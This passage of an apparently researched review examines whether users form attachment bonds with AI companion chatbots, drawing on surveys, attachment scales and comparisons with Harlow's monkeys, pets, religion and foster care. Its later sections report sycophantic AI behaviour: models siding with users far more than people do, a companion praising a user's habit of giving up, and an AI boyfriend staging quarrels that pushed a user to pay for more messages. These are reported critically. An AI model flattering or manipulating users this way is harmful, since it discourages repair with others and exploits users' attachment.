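### Evidence for closeness

The evidence for closeness is fairly good among people who use dedicated companions. Tianling Xie and Iryna Pentina interviewed 14 Replika users, who talked to the app daily for anywhere from minutes to hours. De Freitas recounts that some kept it open while they worked and others talked to it at lunch or before bed. A sample of 14 is too small to show how common this is, and a daily routine may be only a habit. Some users also opened the app because they needed support, which resembles attachment more.

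In a later study, De Freitas and colleagues asked Replika users how close they felt to their companion and to various people, brands and apps. They felt closer to the companion than to anyone except a family member, close friends included. In a similar study, ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship. The difference could come from the products or from the people who choose them. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), which compared highly engaged users of both, found that the Replika users had a more positive view of AI in general. It also found that users of either product moved between treating it as an assistant and as a companion, so which product a person uses is a poor guide to their bond with it.

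Feeling close to a chatbot is weak evidence of attachment, because closeness can develop very quickly. Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* (2026) describes two online studies in which people came to feel close to an AI chatbot, especially when they did not know it was one. The news site Silicon Canals describes experiments in which students spent 15 minutes on increasingly personal questions, which is too little time to form an attachment. Telling them that their partner was an AI reduced the closeness but did not remove it. Most users do not feel especially close to their chatbots, according to PsyPost's *Neuroticism predicts stronger emotional bonds with AI chatbots*, which reports a survey with fairly low average scores for emotional closeness.

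### What the four-country survey measured

The largest survey of attachment to chatbots, published in *Technology in Society* in 2026, covered 7,027 people in Germany, China, South Africa and the United States. According to Silicon Canals, at least a third reported one or more behaviours that the researchers linked to attachment, and 20.94% named a chatbot as their first choice for sharing secrets. osna.fm's *Chatbot Bonds*, apparently describing the same survey, reports that 60% used polite language with their chatbot and 35% missed it after a period without it. More than a third saw it as a friend, rising to 48% among users of social chatbots such as Replika.

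Some of these behaviours have little to do with attachment. People are polite to strangers, and *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites research from the 1980s and 1990s in which people followed norms of politeness even with the computers of the time. Sharing secrets is more personal, but people may do it with a chatbot because they think nothing will come of it. In the four-country survey, 68% felt a sense of privacy and 57% valued being able to talk without judgement. Missing the chatbot is closer to what attachment theory describes, though people also miss television series.

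Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people with larger social networks reported stronger attachment to chatbots. This counts against the idea that only isolated people form these bonds, but it doesn't show that the users' human relationships were reliable. Someone may know many people and still have nobody to call at night. Emotional attachment was also strongly associated with signs of dependence. The survey collected all its answers at one point in time, so it can't show whether one led to the other. Questions about missing a chatbot could also easily raise a person's score on both.

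### Evidence for a safe haven

In experiments, talking to a companion has relieved loneliness for a while, but the participants talked to it because researchers had asked them to. Such experiments can show that a companion gives comfort, but not that people turn to it for comfort on their own, as they would to a safe haven.

Surveys provide more evidence on that. In the Common Sense Media survey of American teenagers, 12% had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. Among Yang and Oshio's participants, 20% would want to be with AI when upset. De Freitas also cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. If their accounts are accurate, those users turned to it in extreme distress. Companions therefore probably serve as a safe haven for some people, but only for a minority in both of the broader samples.

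### Why the evidence for a secure base is weakest

De Freitas concedes that the evidence for a secure base is the most tentative of the four. In one six-week study, students who used a wellness companion app came to feel more connected to their university than students without it. The comparison group was given no substitute activity, so another pleasant daily activity might have had the same effect.

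De Freitas also cites a finding that 18% of teenagers had used AI companions to practise social interactions, but people can practise with a companion without drawing any security from it. In another study he cites, people who saw their companion as more humanlike later reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. Those effects were self-reported, and they need not come from feeling safe enough to explore.

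Liu, Lo and colleagues (2026) surveyed 612 people in mainland China for *Pathways of long-term AI virtual companion app use on users' attachment emotions*. Users who were more attached to their companion tended to be less lonely, happier and clearer about who they were, and people with those traits took more part in offline social life. Liu and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which attachment comes first and social life last. But they asked everything in a single survey, so the results also fit the reverse order, in which people with good social lives are happier and find it easier to enjoy a companion.

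A better test could adapt Feeney's puzzle experiment with couples. A researcher could ask users to attempt a difficult task after talking to their companion, after talking to a friend, or after neither, and then measure how long they persisted alone. If the companion were a secure base, users should persist longer after talking to it and consult it less while they worked. A user who kept returning to the app for reassurance would show the opposite pattern, even if he described the companion warmly.

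### Whether the evidence adds up to attachment

The evidence for the four functions comes from different people. The evidence on daily routines comes from Replika users, on emotional support largely from teenagers and experimental participants, and on the connection to university from students. De Freitas could reasonably say that no single study has to prove the case if evidence for all four functions points the same way. But an attachment is one person's bond with one figure. If one user keeps the app open all day and another turns to it in a crisis, neither has shown an attachment.

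A critical review by Impram, Szabo and colleagues in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* (2026) found that 12 studies fell short of showing attachment. Other reviews found problems with measurement. Dagnino and colleagues examined eight studies of psychological and emotional dependence, only three of which measured it as attachment. The other five used addiction frameworks, even though they were studying attachment-related behaviour. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, rated 16 of 22 empirical studies of engagement with conversational AI as weaker evidence and the other six as moderate. Yan rated the studies alone, so another reviewer might have judged some differently, and did not keep a complete record of the searches.

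None of this shows that users are not attached. The direct tests are mostly missing, and some users probably would pass them.

### What scales of attachment to AI measure

After their pilot, Yang and Oshio developed the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS). They drew up 20 statements, many adapted from questionnaires about people and pets, tested them on 63 people, and kept the seven that grouped most clearly. Four measure attachment anxiety towards AI, such as needing shows of affection from it or wishing its feelings were as strong as one's own. Three measure avoidance, such as discomfort with opening up to AI. In a further study of 242 people, the statements fell into the same two groups, and scores taken a month apart correlated at .69, which is acceptable for a new scale.

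EHARS cannot show whether someone is attached to an AI. It measures how anxious or avoidant people are towards AI without establishing that they have a bond with it. A man who uses ChatGPT only for spreadsheets may well agree that he is uncomfortable opening up to it, and he would then score high on avoidance despite having no bond with it. The average anxiety score among the 242 participants was only 2.26 out of 7, so most did not want affection from AI.

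Yang and Oshio describe anxiety towards AI as including a fear of inadequate responses, but none of the four anxiety statements in the EHARS mentions fear. They also dropped a statement about worrying that one might become dependent on AI, so a high score does not measure dependence either. Anxiety towards AI correlated only .17 with anxiety towards people, and avoidance towards AI did not correlate with avoidance towards people. A therapist who knew how a client behaved with partners could therefore predict very little about the client's EHARS scores.

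Other scales measure different things under the name "attachment." *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale that Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed in five studies with 1,259 people. The scale covers emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and treating AI with respect or moral consideration. Only the first is close to attachment as Bowlby described it. Someone can be attached to a companion without giving up any human contact, and a person who believes in being considerate to machines need not be attached to one.

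Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested another scale with 375 people. Anxiously attached people scored higher on attachment to AI (a coefficient of 0.44) and avoidant people scored lower (−0.53). These coefficients are not directly comparable with Yang and Oshio's correlations of .17 and zero, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the two scales measure different bonds, and that a company could get a very different picture of its users depending on which scale it chose.

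### The parasocial alternative

Some researchers describe the bond as parasocial. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the term in the 1950s for the one-sided but emotional relationships that audiences form with people on radio and television. *Human-AI attachment* (2026) treats a user's bond with AI as a special type of parasocial attachment, which is not reciprocated but does involve direct interaction. It proposes that the bond develops in three stages. People first expect the AI to meet some need, then respond emotionally to how well it does so, and finally form stable expectations of it, much like Bowlby's working models.

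*Human-AI attachment* uses "non-reciprocal" to mean that the user gets support without having to earn or return it. De Freitas lists reciprocity among the features of companions, but he means only that a companion responds to what the user does, so both descriptions can be true. A one-sided bond can also be an attachment, since an infant is attached to its mother even though it does not comfort or protect her in return.

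A more useful difference between the descriptions is what the person does when something goes wrong. A viewer may watch the same presenter every evening, feel that she knows him and be sad when his programme ends, but she doesn't ring him when her father falls ill. If a user treats a companion in much the same way, "parasocial" describes the bond better. If the user goes to the companion first with such news and comes away calmer, the companion has become a safe haven and "parasocial" no longer fits.

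To study how such bonds develop over time, Hwang and colleagues surveyed 303 users of AI companions, then followed 110 of them as they talked once a week for four weeks to a generic chatbot called Study Bot. At first the participants saw Study Bot differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. How they saw their own companion strongly predicted how they saw Study Bot.

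That counts slightly against the claim that users are attached to their companions, because an attachment is to a particular figure. A child does not come to see a new babysitter as a mother after three visits. These surveys may partly measure a general attitude to chatbots that users bring to each new one. However, the study compared participants' perceptions of two chatbots, and someone could describe both similarly but be upset at losing only one. A better test of attachment would be to offer users an equally capable replacement and see whether they accept it.

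### Scoring one user

A hypothetical translator who works from home has talked for eight months to a companion that plays a ship's captain. For four weeks she keeps a diary of when she opens the app, what she does when something goes wrong, and whom she consults before attempting anything difficult. The service fails for three days during those weeks. An attachment function counts as met only if she shows the behaviour in the situation that calls for it, so calling the captain "comforting" is not enough to make him a safe haven.

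| Function | What the diary shows | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | She talks to the captain on every day the service works, including days when nothing is wrong, and takes him on holiday. | Yes |
| Safe haven | She loses a client, has a high fever and quarrels with her mother. Each time she rings her brother. She tells the captain about the quarrel two days later and feels no calmer afterwards. | No |
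| Secure base | She agrees to give her first conference talk after a former colleague encourages her. The captain plays no part in her decision or her preparation. | No |
| Separation distress | During the failure she checks the app repeatedly, feels low and turns down another character that a friend recommends. Her mood lifts when the captain returns. | Yes |

The bond meets two of the four conditions. A survey about whether she missed her chatbot, thought of it as a friend and spoke to it politely would probably classify her as attached. On the WHOTO, she might well name the captain for both questions about closeness. But she turns to her brother when she is in trouble, and her bond with the captain is more like a viewer's bond with a favourite character, except that the captain answers her.

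Four weeks may be too short to include a serious crisis, so a single bad night could change her score for safe haven. Even if the result holds, it does not rule out dependence. If the captain no longer amused her and she still could not stop opening the app, she would be dependent on a companion that had never been her safe haven or secure base.

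## What earlier substitutes for human attachment figures did and did not provide

A substitute figure is anything that takes over some functions of a missing or unreliable human attachment figure. Long before AI companions existed, psychologists studied several kinds, from cloth dummies, which cannot respond, to foster parents. Experiments on AI companions have seldom followed people for years, but some of these earlier studies did, so they offer a rough guide to what long-term use of a companion might do.

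### Harlow's cloth mothers

In the 1950s Harry Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, took newborn rhesus monkeys from their mothers and gave them dummies instead. *The Nature of Love* (Harlow, 1958) describes an experiment with eight infants. Each had two dummy mothers in its cage, one covered in soft terry cloth and the other made of bare wire mesh. Four infants got their milk from the cloth mother and four from the wire mother. If feeding created the bond, as most psychologists then believed, each monkey should have become attached to the dummy that fed it.

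Both groups of infant monkeys preferred the cloth mother. *Love in Infant Monkeys* reports that infants fed by the wire mother spent no more time on it than feeding required. Four other monkeys, which first had access to the surrogate mothers at about eight months, came to spend eight to ten hours a day on the cloth mother and less than an hour on the wire one. Infants that had the cloth mother from birth spent nearly twice as long on it, which implies roughly 15 to 18 hours a day.

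The cloth mother also served as a safe haven. When Harlow confronted the infants with a mechanical teddy bear that beat a drum, they fled to the cloth mother and rubbed against it, whichever mother had fed them. Once calm, they looked at the bear, and some approached it. To test whether the cloth mother also served as a secure base, Harlow put infants in a strange room full of unfamiliar objects. With the cloth mother present, they clung to it at first and then explored, returning to it between objects. Without it, they often froze or screamed and scored about twice as high for signs of distress, and having the wire mother there made no difference.

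Touch seems to have mattered less once the monkeys had bonded with the cloth mother. In the months after Harlow separated them from it, he sometimes put it in the room under a clear plastic box. The monkeys were frustrated at first, but they soon used the box as a base for exploring and were nearly as calm as when they could hold the cloth mother. This slightly weakens the objection that a chatbot cannot be an attachment figure because it cannot touch anyone, although these monkeys had already spent more than five months clinging to the cloth mother.

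Harlow was proud of his cloth mother. He pointed out that it was available 24 hours a day, had endless patience and never scolded or bit, all of which could be said of many AI companions. After observing two infant monkeys with their real mothers, he judged that they loved their mothers no more than the other monkeys loved the cloth one, and that they felt no more secure.

Researchers found the damage when they looked at how such monkeys got on with other monkeys. Arling and Harlow (1967), in *Effects of social deprivation on maternal behavior of rhesus monkeys*, found that females raised without their mothers or early contact with peers were clearly deficient in basic maternal behaviour. Bastian, Sponberg and colleagues (2003), in *Long-Term Effects of Infant Rearing Condition on the Acquisition of Dominance Rank*, cite several studies in which monkeys raised alone with dummies developed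 poorly in play, aggression, affection and sexual behaviour. A test of comfort and exploration would have missed these problems. Similarly, an AI companion could serve all four functions of attachment for a user and still leave him worse at dealing with people.

Bastian and colleagues' own study helps to identify the cause. For roughly their first six months, some monkeys lived with their mothers in a social group, some lived with three or four peers day and night, and some lived alone with a cloth dummy except for two to three hours a day with peers. From the age of about one, they all lived together. Among 53 three-year-olds, the monkeys raised alone with a dummy ranked lowest in dominance, and the other two groups did not differ. Among 38 adult females, the mother-raised monkeys outranked both other groups. The peer-raised adults ranked somewhat higher than those raised alone with a dummy,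 but there were only six peer-raised adults and the difference was not statistically significant.

The peer-raised monkeys also had cloth dummies and differed from the lowest-ranking monkeys only in how much time they spent with peers, so too little live company, rather than the dummy, probably caused the low rank. Zhang (2017), in *Consequences of early adverse rearing experience (EARE) on development*, describes research in which dummies helped isolated monkeys, who became less disturbed and began crude social contact with one another. But Zhang also cites a study in which monkeys raised with a dummy and limited time with peers bit themselves more than peer-raised or mother-raised monkeys did.

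An AI companion is more like a peer than a dummy in that it responds. Bastian and colleagues suggest that constant peers gave the young monkeys feedback on their behaviour, but that mothers do more to discipline bad behaviour, which may be why the peer-raised monkeys fared worse as adults than as juveniles. A sycophantic companion also responds but rarely corrects its user. If the parallel holds, someone who relies mainly on such a companion might manage well for some time before the lack of correction showed. This evidence is only suggestive, because the juveniles and adults in the study were different animals.

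It is less clear whether the damage can be undone. Conti, Hansman and colleagues (2012), in *Primate Evidence on the Late Health Effects of Early Life Adversity*, studied 231 monkeys randomly assigned at birth to the same three kinds of upbringing. They found that being raised without a mother did lasting harm to health, and that a normal social life later did not make up for it. Social behaviour may be easier to repair. Harlow and Suomi (1971), in *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys*, report that isolated monkeys recovered only a little when put with normal peers of their own age. But *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* reports that contact with younger peers appeared to reverse many of the effects of early separation, perhaps because younger monkeys were less intimidating. That would support letting a very shy person practise with an undemanding companion, except that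 the young monkeys were real partners who could play, cling and walk away.

### Possessions and television programmes

Adults also turn to things that cannot respond to them. In *Attachment to objects as compensation for close others' perceived unreliability* (2012), Keefer, Landau and colleagues tested whether people become more attached to their belongings when other people seem unreliable. Scientific American's *Why We Become So Attached to Our Belongings* describes the first of their three experiments. Some participants wrote about three recent times when someone close had let them down, while others wrote about being let down by a stranger or by themselves. Only those who wrote about someone close became less sure they could count on others and reported more attachment to their belongings.

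In the second experiment, Keefer and colleagues traced this effect to attachment anxiety and found no such role for avoidance. In the third, they took away a belonging that participants valued. Participants they had made unsure of their relationships were more anxious without it and more eager to get it back, regardless of how useful they thought it was for their relationships. So the belonging seems to have been more than a means of reaching other people. Similarly, a user of an AI companion might open the app more often in the week after a friend forgets his birthday, even if he has never thought of himself as lonely.

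Belongings can also give people some confidence. Keefer, in *The Use of Material Objects as a Secure Base*, found that a threat made people less willing to explore, but not if he had first reminded them of an object they valued. He measured people's intentions, which are weaker evidence than the exploration Harlow observed in monkeys.

People who are strongly attached to objects tend to have poorer wellbeing, but the attachment may not be the cause. Keefer and Rothschild (2021), in *Attachment Anxiety Mitigates the Well-Being Costs of Object Attachment*, surveyed 394 people and collected diaries from another 413. Among people who felt insecure about others, the link with poor wellbeing disappeared and was sometimes reversed. In the diaries, people also tended to have better wellbeing than usual when they were more attached to objects than usual. Similarly, heavy users of AI companions might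 be unhappier on average than light users, even if each of them feels better on days when they use the companion more. A survey that compares heavy and light users only once could not detect that daily improvement.

Television programmes offer something closer to company because they have characters and presenters, though these cannot respond to the viewer. In *Social surrogacy*, Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg (2009) reported four studies testing whether favourite programmes can give people a sense of belonging. In the first, according to the University at Buffalo, 701 undergraduates answered questions about loneliness and their viewing, and reported turning to favourite programmes when they were lonely. This could simply be because lonely people have more free evenings.

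The later experiments by Derrick and colleagues provide stronger evidence. Threats to a close relationship usually lower people's mood and self-esteem and make them feel rejected. In these experiments, thinking about a favourite programme protected people against these effects, but thinking about one they did not especially like did not. If distraction alone were responsible, either programme should have worked equally well. In the fourth study, thinking about a favourite programme also made words related to rejection come to mind less readily.

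Derrick and colleagues called their evidence preliminary, and it concerns short-term feelings. It doesn't show whether viewers who felt better then rang a friend or watched another episode. Still, if thinking about a television programme can ease a feeling of rejection, it is unsurprising that an AI companion can ease loneliness for an evening. Evidence that a companion comforts people therefore doesn't show that it does anything else a good friend does.

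### God and the question of who benefits

Believers think of God as responding to them, although nobody else can observe the response. Research on attachment to God has produced the clearest account of a dispute that also matters for AI companions. *Attachment to God Part 5* (2006) credits the psychologist Lee Kirkpatrick with first setting it out. The compensation hypothesis, an idea that goes back to Freud, holds that people whose parents gave them too little love find in God the parent they lacked. The correspondence hypothesis, which the psychologist Pehr Granqvist has done much to develop, holds that a person's relationship with God resembles their relationships with people. For example, a woman who fears that her husband will leave her would also tend to doubt that God loves her.

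In *Experimental findings on god as an attachment figure*, Granqvist, Mikulincer and colleagues found that Israeli Jews' attachment to other people matched their attachment to God and their image of God, as earlier researchers had found in other groups. In three further studies, Granqvist and colleagues confirmed that a threat brings God to believers' minds, much as it does a human attachment figure. They also found that the word "God", flashed too briefly to notice, brought to mind words connected with a secure base. Kupor and colleagues found that reminders of God also made people more willing to take risks to explore. The effect was strongest in people securely attached to God, so those who already felt secure seem to have gained most.

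Compensation is mainly about who turns to God, while correspondence is about what the relationship is then like, so the two hypotheses conflict less than they seem to. An insecure man could turn to God because people have failed him and then worry that God will fail him too. *Religion as attachment* treats the hypotheses as two routes to religion. Secure people may adopt the religion of sensitive parents, while insecure people may use religion to manage distress. The paper also suggests that people who take the second route may gradually gain "earned security", which means becoming secure through a later relationship.

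Earned security is a hopeful prediction about AI companions. A user who has learned to expect rejection would find the companion patient every night, revise his working models and become less anxious with people. If correspondence holds instead, he would relate to the companion as he does to people and repeatedly ask whether it still liked him. So far the evidence for correspondence with AI is weak, since Yang and Oshio found that people's attachment scores for AI were only slightly related to their scores for people. That finding does not confirm earned security, which would require people's anxiety about other people to fall over months of use.

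The comparison with God is also imperfect because religion usually brings people together. A convert may grow more secure because members of her congregation visit her when she is ill, and an AI companion does not provide such a community.

### Pets

Unlike God, a pet visibly responds. *Pets as safe havens and secure bases* (Zilcha-Mano, Mikulincer and Shaver, 2012) tested two functions of attachment in experiments with pet owners. In the first study, 165 owners listed life goals and rated their confidence of achieving them. In the second, 120 owners did a stressful task while the researchers measured their blood pressure. In both studies, some owners had their pet with them, some only thought about it, and the rest did neither. Owners who had their pet with them or in mind listed more goals, were more confident and had lower blood pressure than the rest.

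This is better evidence for a secure base than anything published about AI companions, although listing a goal is not the same as achieving it. The effect of merely thinking about the pet is especially useful because a secure base should still work when it is out of sight. A user who feels braver only while typing to a companion is getting more limited reassurance.

According to Pacific Standard's *Who Needs Dr. Phil When You Have Dr. Fido?*, the benefits appeared only in people who had a loving bond with their pet. Zilcha-Mano and colleagues had earlier proposed, in *An attachment perspective on human-pet relationships*, that owners differ in how anxious or avoidant they are towards their pets, just as they do towards people. Few dogs give their owners reason to fear rejection, so an owner who does fear it has probably brought at least some of that fear to the relationship. An AI companion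 designed never to reject its user might leave the same fear in place.

### Foster parents and daycare staff

Human substitutes can, at least in principle, do everything that a parent can. The best test of them is the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes as the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutions. Starting in 2001, the researchers recruited 136 children, aged 22 months on average, from six institutions in Bucharest. They found and trained foster families, then drew names from a hat to decide which children would go to those families and which would stay in institutional care. For comparison, they also recruited 72 children who lived with their own families. They followed the children to the age of 16.

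The institutions gave the children food and shelter, but each carer looked after about twelve children, according to *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*. Without random assignment, families might have chosen the healthiest or most affectionate children, and any later advantage could have come from that choice. Studies of people who choose to use an AI companion have the same weakness, because those people may already differ from people who don't.

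According to the summary in *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children*, inhibited symptoms, in which a child hardly seeks or accepts comfort, declined when the children's care improved. Disinhibited symptoms, in which a child goes to strangers as readily as to familiar adults, declined more slowly, and their improvement was linked to earlier placement. In other groups of foster and adopted children, disinhibited symptoms persisted in some studies but declined in a more recent one.

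If disinhibited symptoms do last longer, learning to accept comfort may be easier than learning whom to accept it from. Bowlby thought a healthy personality needed both. An AI companion could help a withdrawn user accept comfort by getting him used to talking about what upsets him, without teaching him whom to accept it from.

Children in daycare are a better comparison for most companion users, because they keep their existing attachment figures. The psychologist Lieselotte Ahnert and colleagues pooled 40 studies of 2,876 children, aged about two and a half on average. HealthDay's *Children in Day Care Still Most Strongly Attached to Parents* reports that the children did not form stronger bonds with their carers than with their parents. According to Live Science's *Day Care Providers No Substitute for Mom*, they were less likely to be securely attached to a carer than to a parent, though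 secure attachment to a carer was more likely the longer they had been enrolled. Ahnert concluded that people should not regard carers as "mother substitutes".

A child's security of attachment to a parent correlated only modestly with their security of attachment to a carer. Security with the carer was strongly related to how the carer treated the whole group of children. A new bond therefore depends a good deal on how the new figure behaves, not just on earlier bonds. This suggests that two AI companions could produce quite different bonds in the same user, and that the user's attachment history would predict either bond poorly.

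### Why the comparison is weaker for adults

Comfort is the easiest thing for a substitute to provide. A cloth dummy, a favourite programme and a pet in another room can all provide some of it. But in the monkey studies, social ability depended on time with live partners. An AI companion can hold a conversation, which may help with some of what live partners teach, such as taking turns or finding words for a feeling. But people also learn from dealing with friends who are bored, offended or busy, and a companion that never acts this way gives its user no such practice.

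Whether a substitute adds to human bonds or replaces them seems to depend on what other bonds are available. Daycare carers supplemented parents, whom the children still saw every evening. Harlow's monkeys had no mother to go back to, so the dummy could not have replaced one. The experiments on possessions and television did not test whether people saw less of their friends. An AI companion is not to blame for isolation that came before it, but it could still affect a busy social life.

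Insecure people may have the most reason to use a substitute but may not benefit the most from it. Keefer and colleagues found that doubting other people makes adults turn to objects, which is consistent with using objects to compensate for unreliable people. But people whose bond with God or a pet is already secure or loving seem to benefit most from it. An anxious user could therefore rely on an AI companion more than other users do and get less security from each conversation.

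The most serious findings come from infants and young animals, and they don't apply well to adults. The monkeys never got to learn how to live with others, whereas most adults who start using a companion learned this long ago and can at worst get out of practice. Adults also have more people to turn to, because a person's network of attachment figures usually grows with age to include friends, partners, teachers and therapists (Mikulincer and Shaver, 2023, *Attachment Theory Expanded*). A retired man who talks to a companion for two hours a night and sees his daughter on Sundays is in a very different position from an infant monkey alone in a cage for 21 hours a day. The comparison is less far-fetched for a lonely thirteen-year-old, who is still learning how friendships work.

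The experiments on adults mostly measured feelings or intentions during a single session, and none of the participants had relied on one substitute every night for years. The long-term evidence is about infants, so neither body of evidence can settle what years of companion use do to an adult.

### Predictions for AI companions

The research on earlier substitutes suggests six predictions that evidence on companions could confirm or refute.

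1. Upset users will feel better after thinking about their own companion than after thinking about a chatbot they don't especially like. If both help equally, the comfort is probably distraction.

2. If a companion is a secure base, thinking about it will make users more willing to attempt something difficult, even when they cannot open the app. If they need to keep consulting it, the companion is giving reassurance without making them more independent.

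3. A user will turn to the companion more after someone close lets them down. If use stays the same whatever happens with other people, habit is a better explanation than compensation.

4. Heavy users will be worse off than light users on average, but the same user will tend to feel better on days of heavier use. If heavier days are regularly followed by worse ones, the companion itself may be doing harm.

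5. Users who have dependable people will still go to them first in a crisis, and their social ability will change little. Isolated users will feel comforted but get no better at dealing with people. If they do make and keep more friends, the comparison with Harlow's monkeys was too gloomy.

6. Anxious users will seek reassurance from the companion much as they do from people, though the link will be modest. If months of use make them less anxious with people as well, that would favour earned security.

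## Where the comparison with human attachment fails

In attachment theory, care that children can count on is supposed to make them secure, as Nivison, Fearon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Annual Research Review*. Secure preschoolers depended on their teachers less than insecure ones did, and the adults in Feeney's studies coped better alone when their partners accepted their dependence. By that logic, an AI companion that is always available should make its users more independent, whereas critics often argue that constant availability makes people dependent.

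A critic who accepts attachment theory therefore can't object to an AI companion just for being available. The critic has to point to some other difference between the companion and a good human attachment figure that changes what the theory predicts. Some of the most obvious differences change those predictions very little.

### Agreement and sensitivity

Attachment researchers don't think availability alone produces security. Ainsworth (1969), in *Maternal Sensitivity Scales*, gave observers a nine-point scale for rating how mothers responded to their babies. A sensitive mother notices her baby's signals, interprets them correctly, and responds promptly and appropriately. A mother may do only some of these things. Ainsworth describes one who understands why her baby is upset but teases or ignores him because she can't see things from his point of view. When a baby is overexcited or wants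 something he shouldn't have, a mother with the highest score acknowledges what he wants and tactfully offers him something else instead of giving in.

AI companions respond promptly, but it is less clear that they respond appropriately. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. One woman had told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating was smart and protected her from getting hurt. She came to trust it more and asked for its judgement more often. A sensitive friend would also have noticed her discouragement, but might have asked what she was about to give up on.

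Even real sensitivity is only modestly correlated with security. In 1997 Marianne De Wolff and Marinus van IJzendoorn pooled the existing studies and found a correlation of .24 between mothers' scores on Ainsworth's scales and their infants' security in the Strange Situation, according to *A short-term longitudinal study of correlates and sequelae of attachment security*. Other qualities, such as how well mother and baby coordinated with each other, were about as strongly correlated with security. A 2024 update, *Maternal and paternal sensitivity*, found a correlation of .25 in a total sample of 22,914, so sensitivity accounts for about 6% of the variation in security.

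These figures come from children and their carers, so they are a poor guide to how a sensitive chatbot would affect an adult. If they did carry over, even an ideally sensitive companion would make its users only slightly more secure. That is a reason to be cautious about blaming bad companions for much of their users' insecurity.

Experiments on sycophancy provide more direct evidence. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

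Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a supportive or critical model for eight turns. Support made people less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the live conversations. People who had talked to the supportive model also felt more in the right and were 13% more inclined to return to it.

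Willingness to return is much weaker than the "dependence" in the paper's title, since people also return to good advisers they could easily do without. The experiments also compared support with criticism, so part of the difference may come from critical replies that prompted people to apologise.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by adding a neutral model, which presented several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made them no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, and no less likely to consider that person's view, than a conversation with the neutral model did. This suggests that criticism accounted for some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found.

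Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. Those with a model had 12 conversations with it about personal dilemmas. People with the sycophantic model felt more understood by it than people with the neutral model did by theirs, and the difference grew over the three weeks. But they felt no better understood by other people. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), although they spent just as much time with others.

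These differences are small, and the researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Still, a secure base should make it easier to approach other people, and the sycophantic model showed no sign of doing that.

Both teams tested general models rather than dedicated companions. However, *Illusions of Intimacy*, which analyzed more than 30,000 conversations shared by users of social chatbots, also found consistently affirming replies. If a companion mainly agrees with its user, attachment theory gives little reason to expect it to make the user secure, however available it is. None of these experiments answered the separate question of whether agreement makes people dependent.

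### Mismatch and repair

Even a companion that understood its user perfectly might leave out the experience of recovering from a misunderstanding. The psychologist Edward Tronick filmed mothers and babies face to face and coded, moment by moment, whether their expressions and behaviour matched. In work published with Jeffrey Cohn in 1989, ordinary pairs matched only about 30% of the time. A mother might smile at a baby who had just turned away, but the pairs often recovered within seconds. Tronick argued that babies learn from these recoveries that a bad moment will pass and that they can help to end it.

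His argument bears on the hope that a patient companion could give an insecure person earned security. Someone who fears that any disagreement will end a relationship needs to have a disagreement and see the relationship survive, which can't happen with a companion that always agrees.

It may also make him expect more difficulty with people. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral model, then thought about raising it with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had used the sycophantic model expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, at about a fifth and a quarter of a standard deviation, and the researchers did not check whether anyone then avoided the conversation.

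Companions misunderstand people, and users can correct them. It is unclear whether this is repair in Tronick's sense, because a chatbot usually gives in at once, which leaves the user nothing to work out with it. Some companions also quarrel. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that her AI boyfriend would angrily block her during arguments. She used up her free daily messages winning him back and then had to pay for more. If an app profits from quarrels, making up after one is poor evidence that the relationship can survive real disagreement.

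The lack of repair probably matters mainly to people who have few other relationships, and even that is a guess, because Tronick's findings come from studies of infants.

### Someone with aims of their own

Bowlby thought attachment changes from about the age of three. A baby tries to keep its mother close, but an older child begins to understand that she has her own plans, and the two can negotiate. A four-year-old who wants a story while his father is cooking may agree to wait until dinner is in the oven. Bowlby called this a goal-corrected partnership, in which each person adjusts their behavior to take account of the other's goals.

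Unlike a person, an AI companion has no chores that take its attention away from the user. It may describe plans that suit its character, but the user doesn't have to accommodate them. Even if an AI system has goals of its own, which is debatable, one built to please people will seldom insist on them. The company that runs it does have goals, and some may conflict with the user's, but the user can't negotiate with the company by talking to its character.

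This difference doesn't prevent attachment, since an infant's bond is one-sided too, but it limits what the user can learn from the relationship. He may feel entirely secure with his companion and still get no practice at giving way to someone who wants to spend Saturday differently, though most adults learned to do that long ago.

### Protection, sacrifice and ownership

In Bowlby's theory, an attachment figure provides protection, but an AI companion can't drive its user to hospital or sit with him until an ambulance arrives. It can suggest a helpline, but De Freitas cites audits in which companion apps often responded inappropriately to depression, anxiety and thoughts of self-harm.

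A bond can form without real protection, however. Harlow's monkeys ran to a cloth dummy that could not have defended them. The theory therefore still predicts that people can become attached to an AI companion and feel safer with it. This false sense of safety is dangerous because a user talking to his companion may put off calling someone who could come to help.

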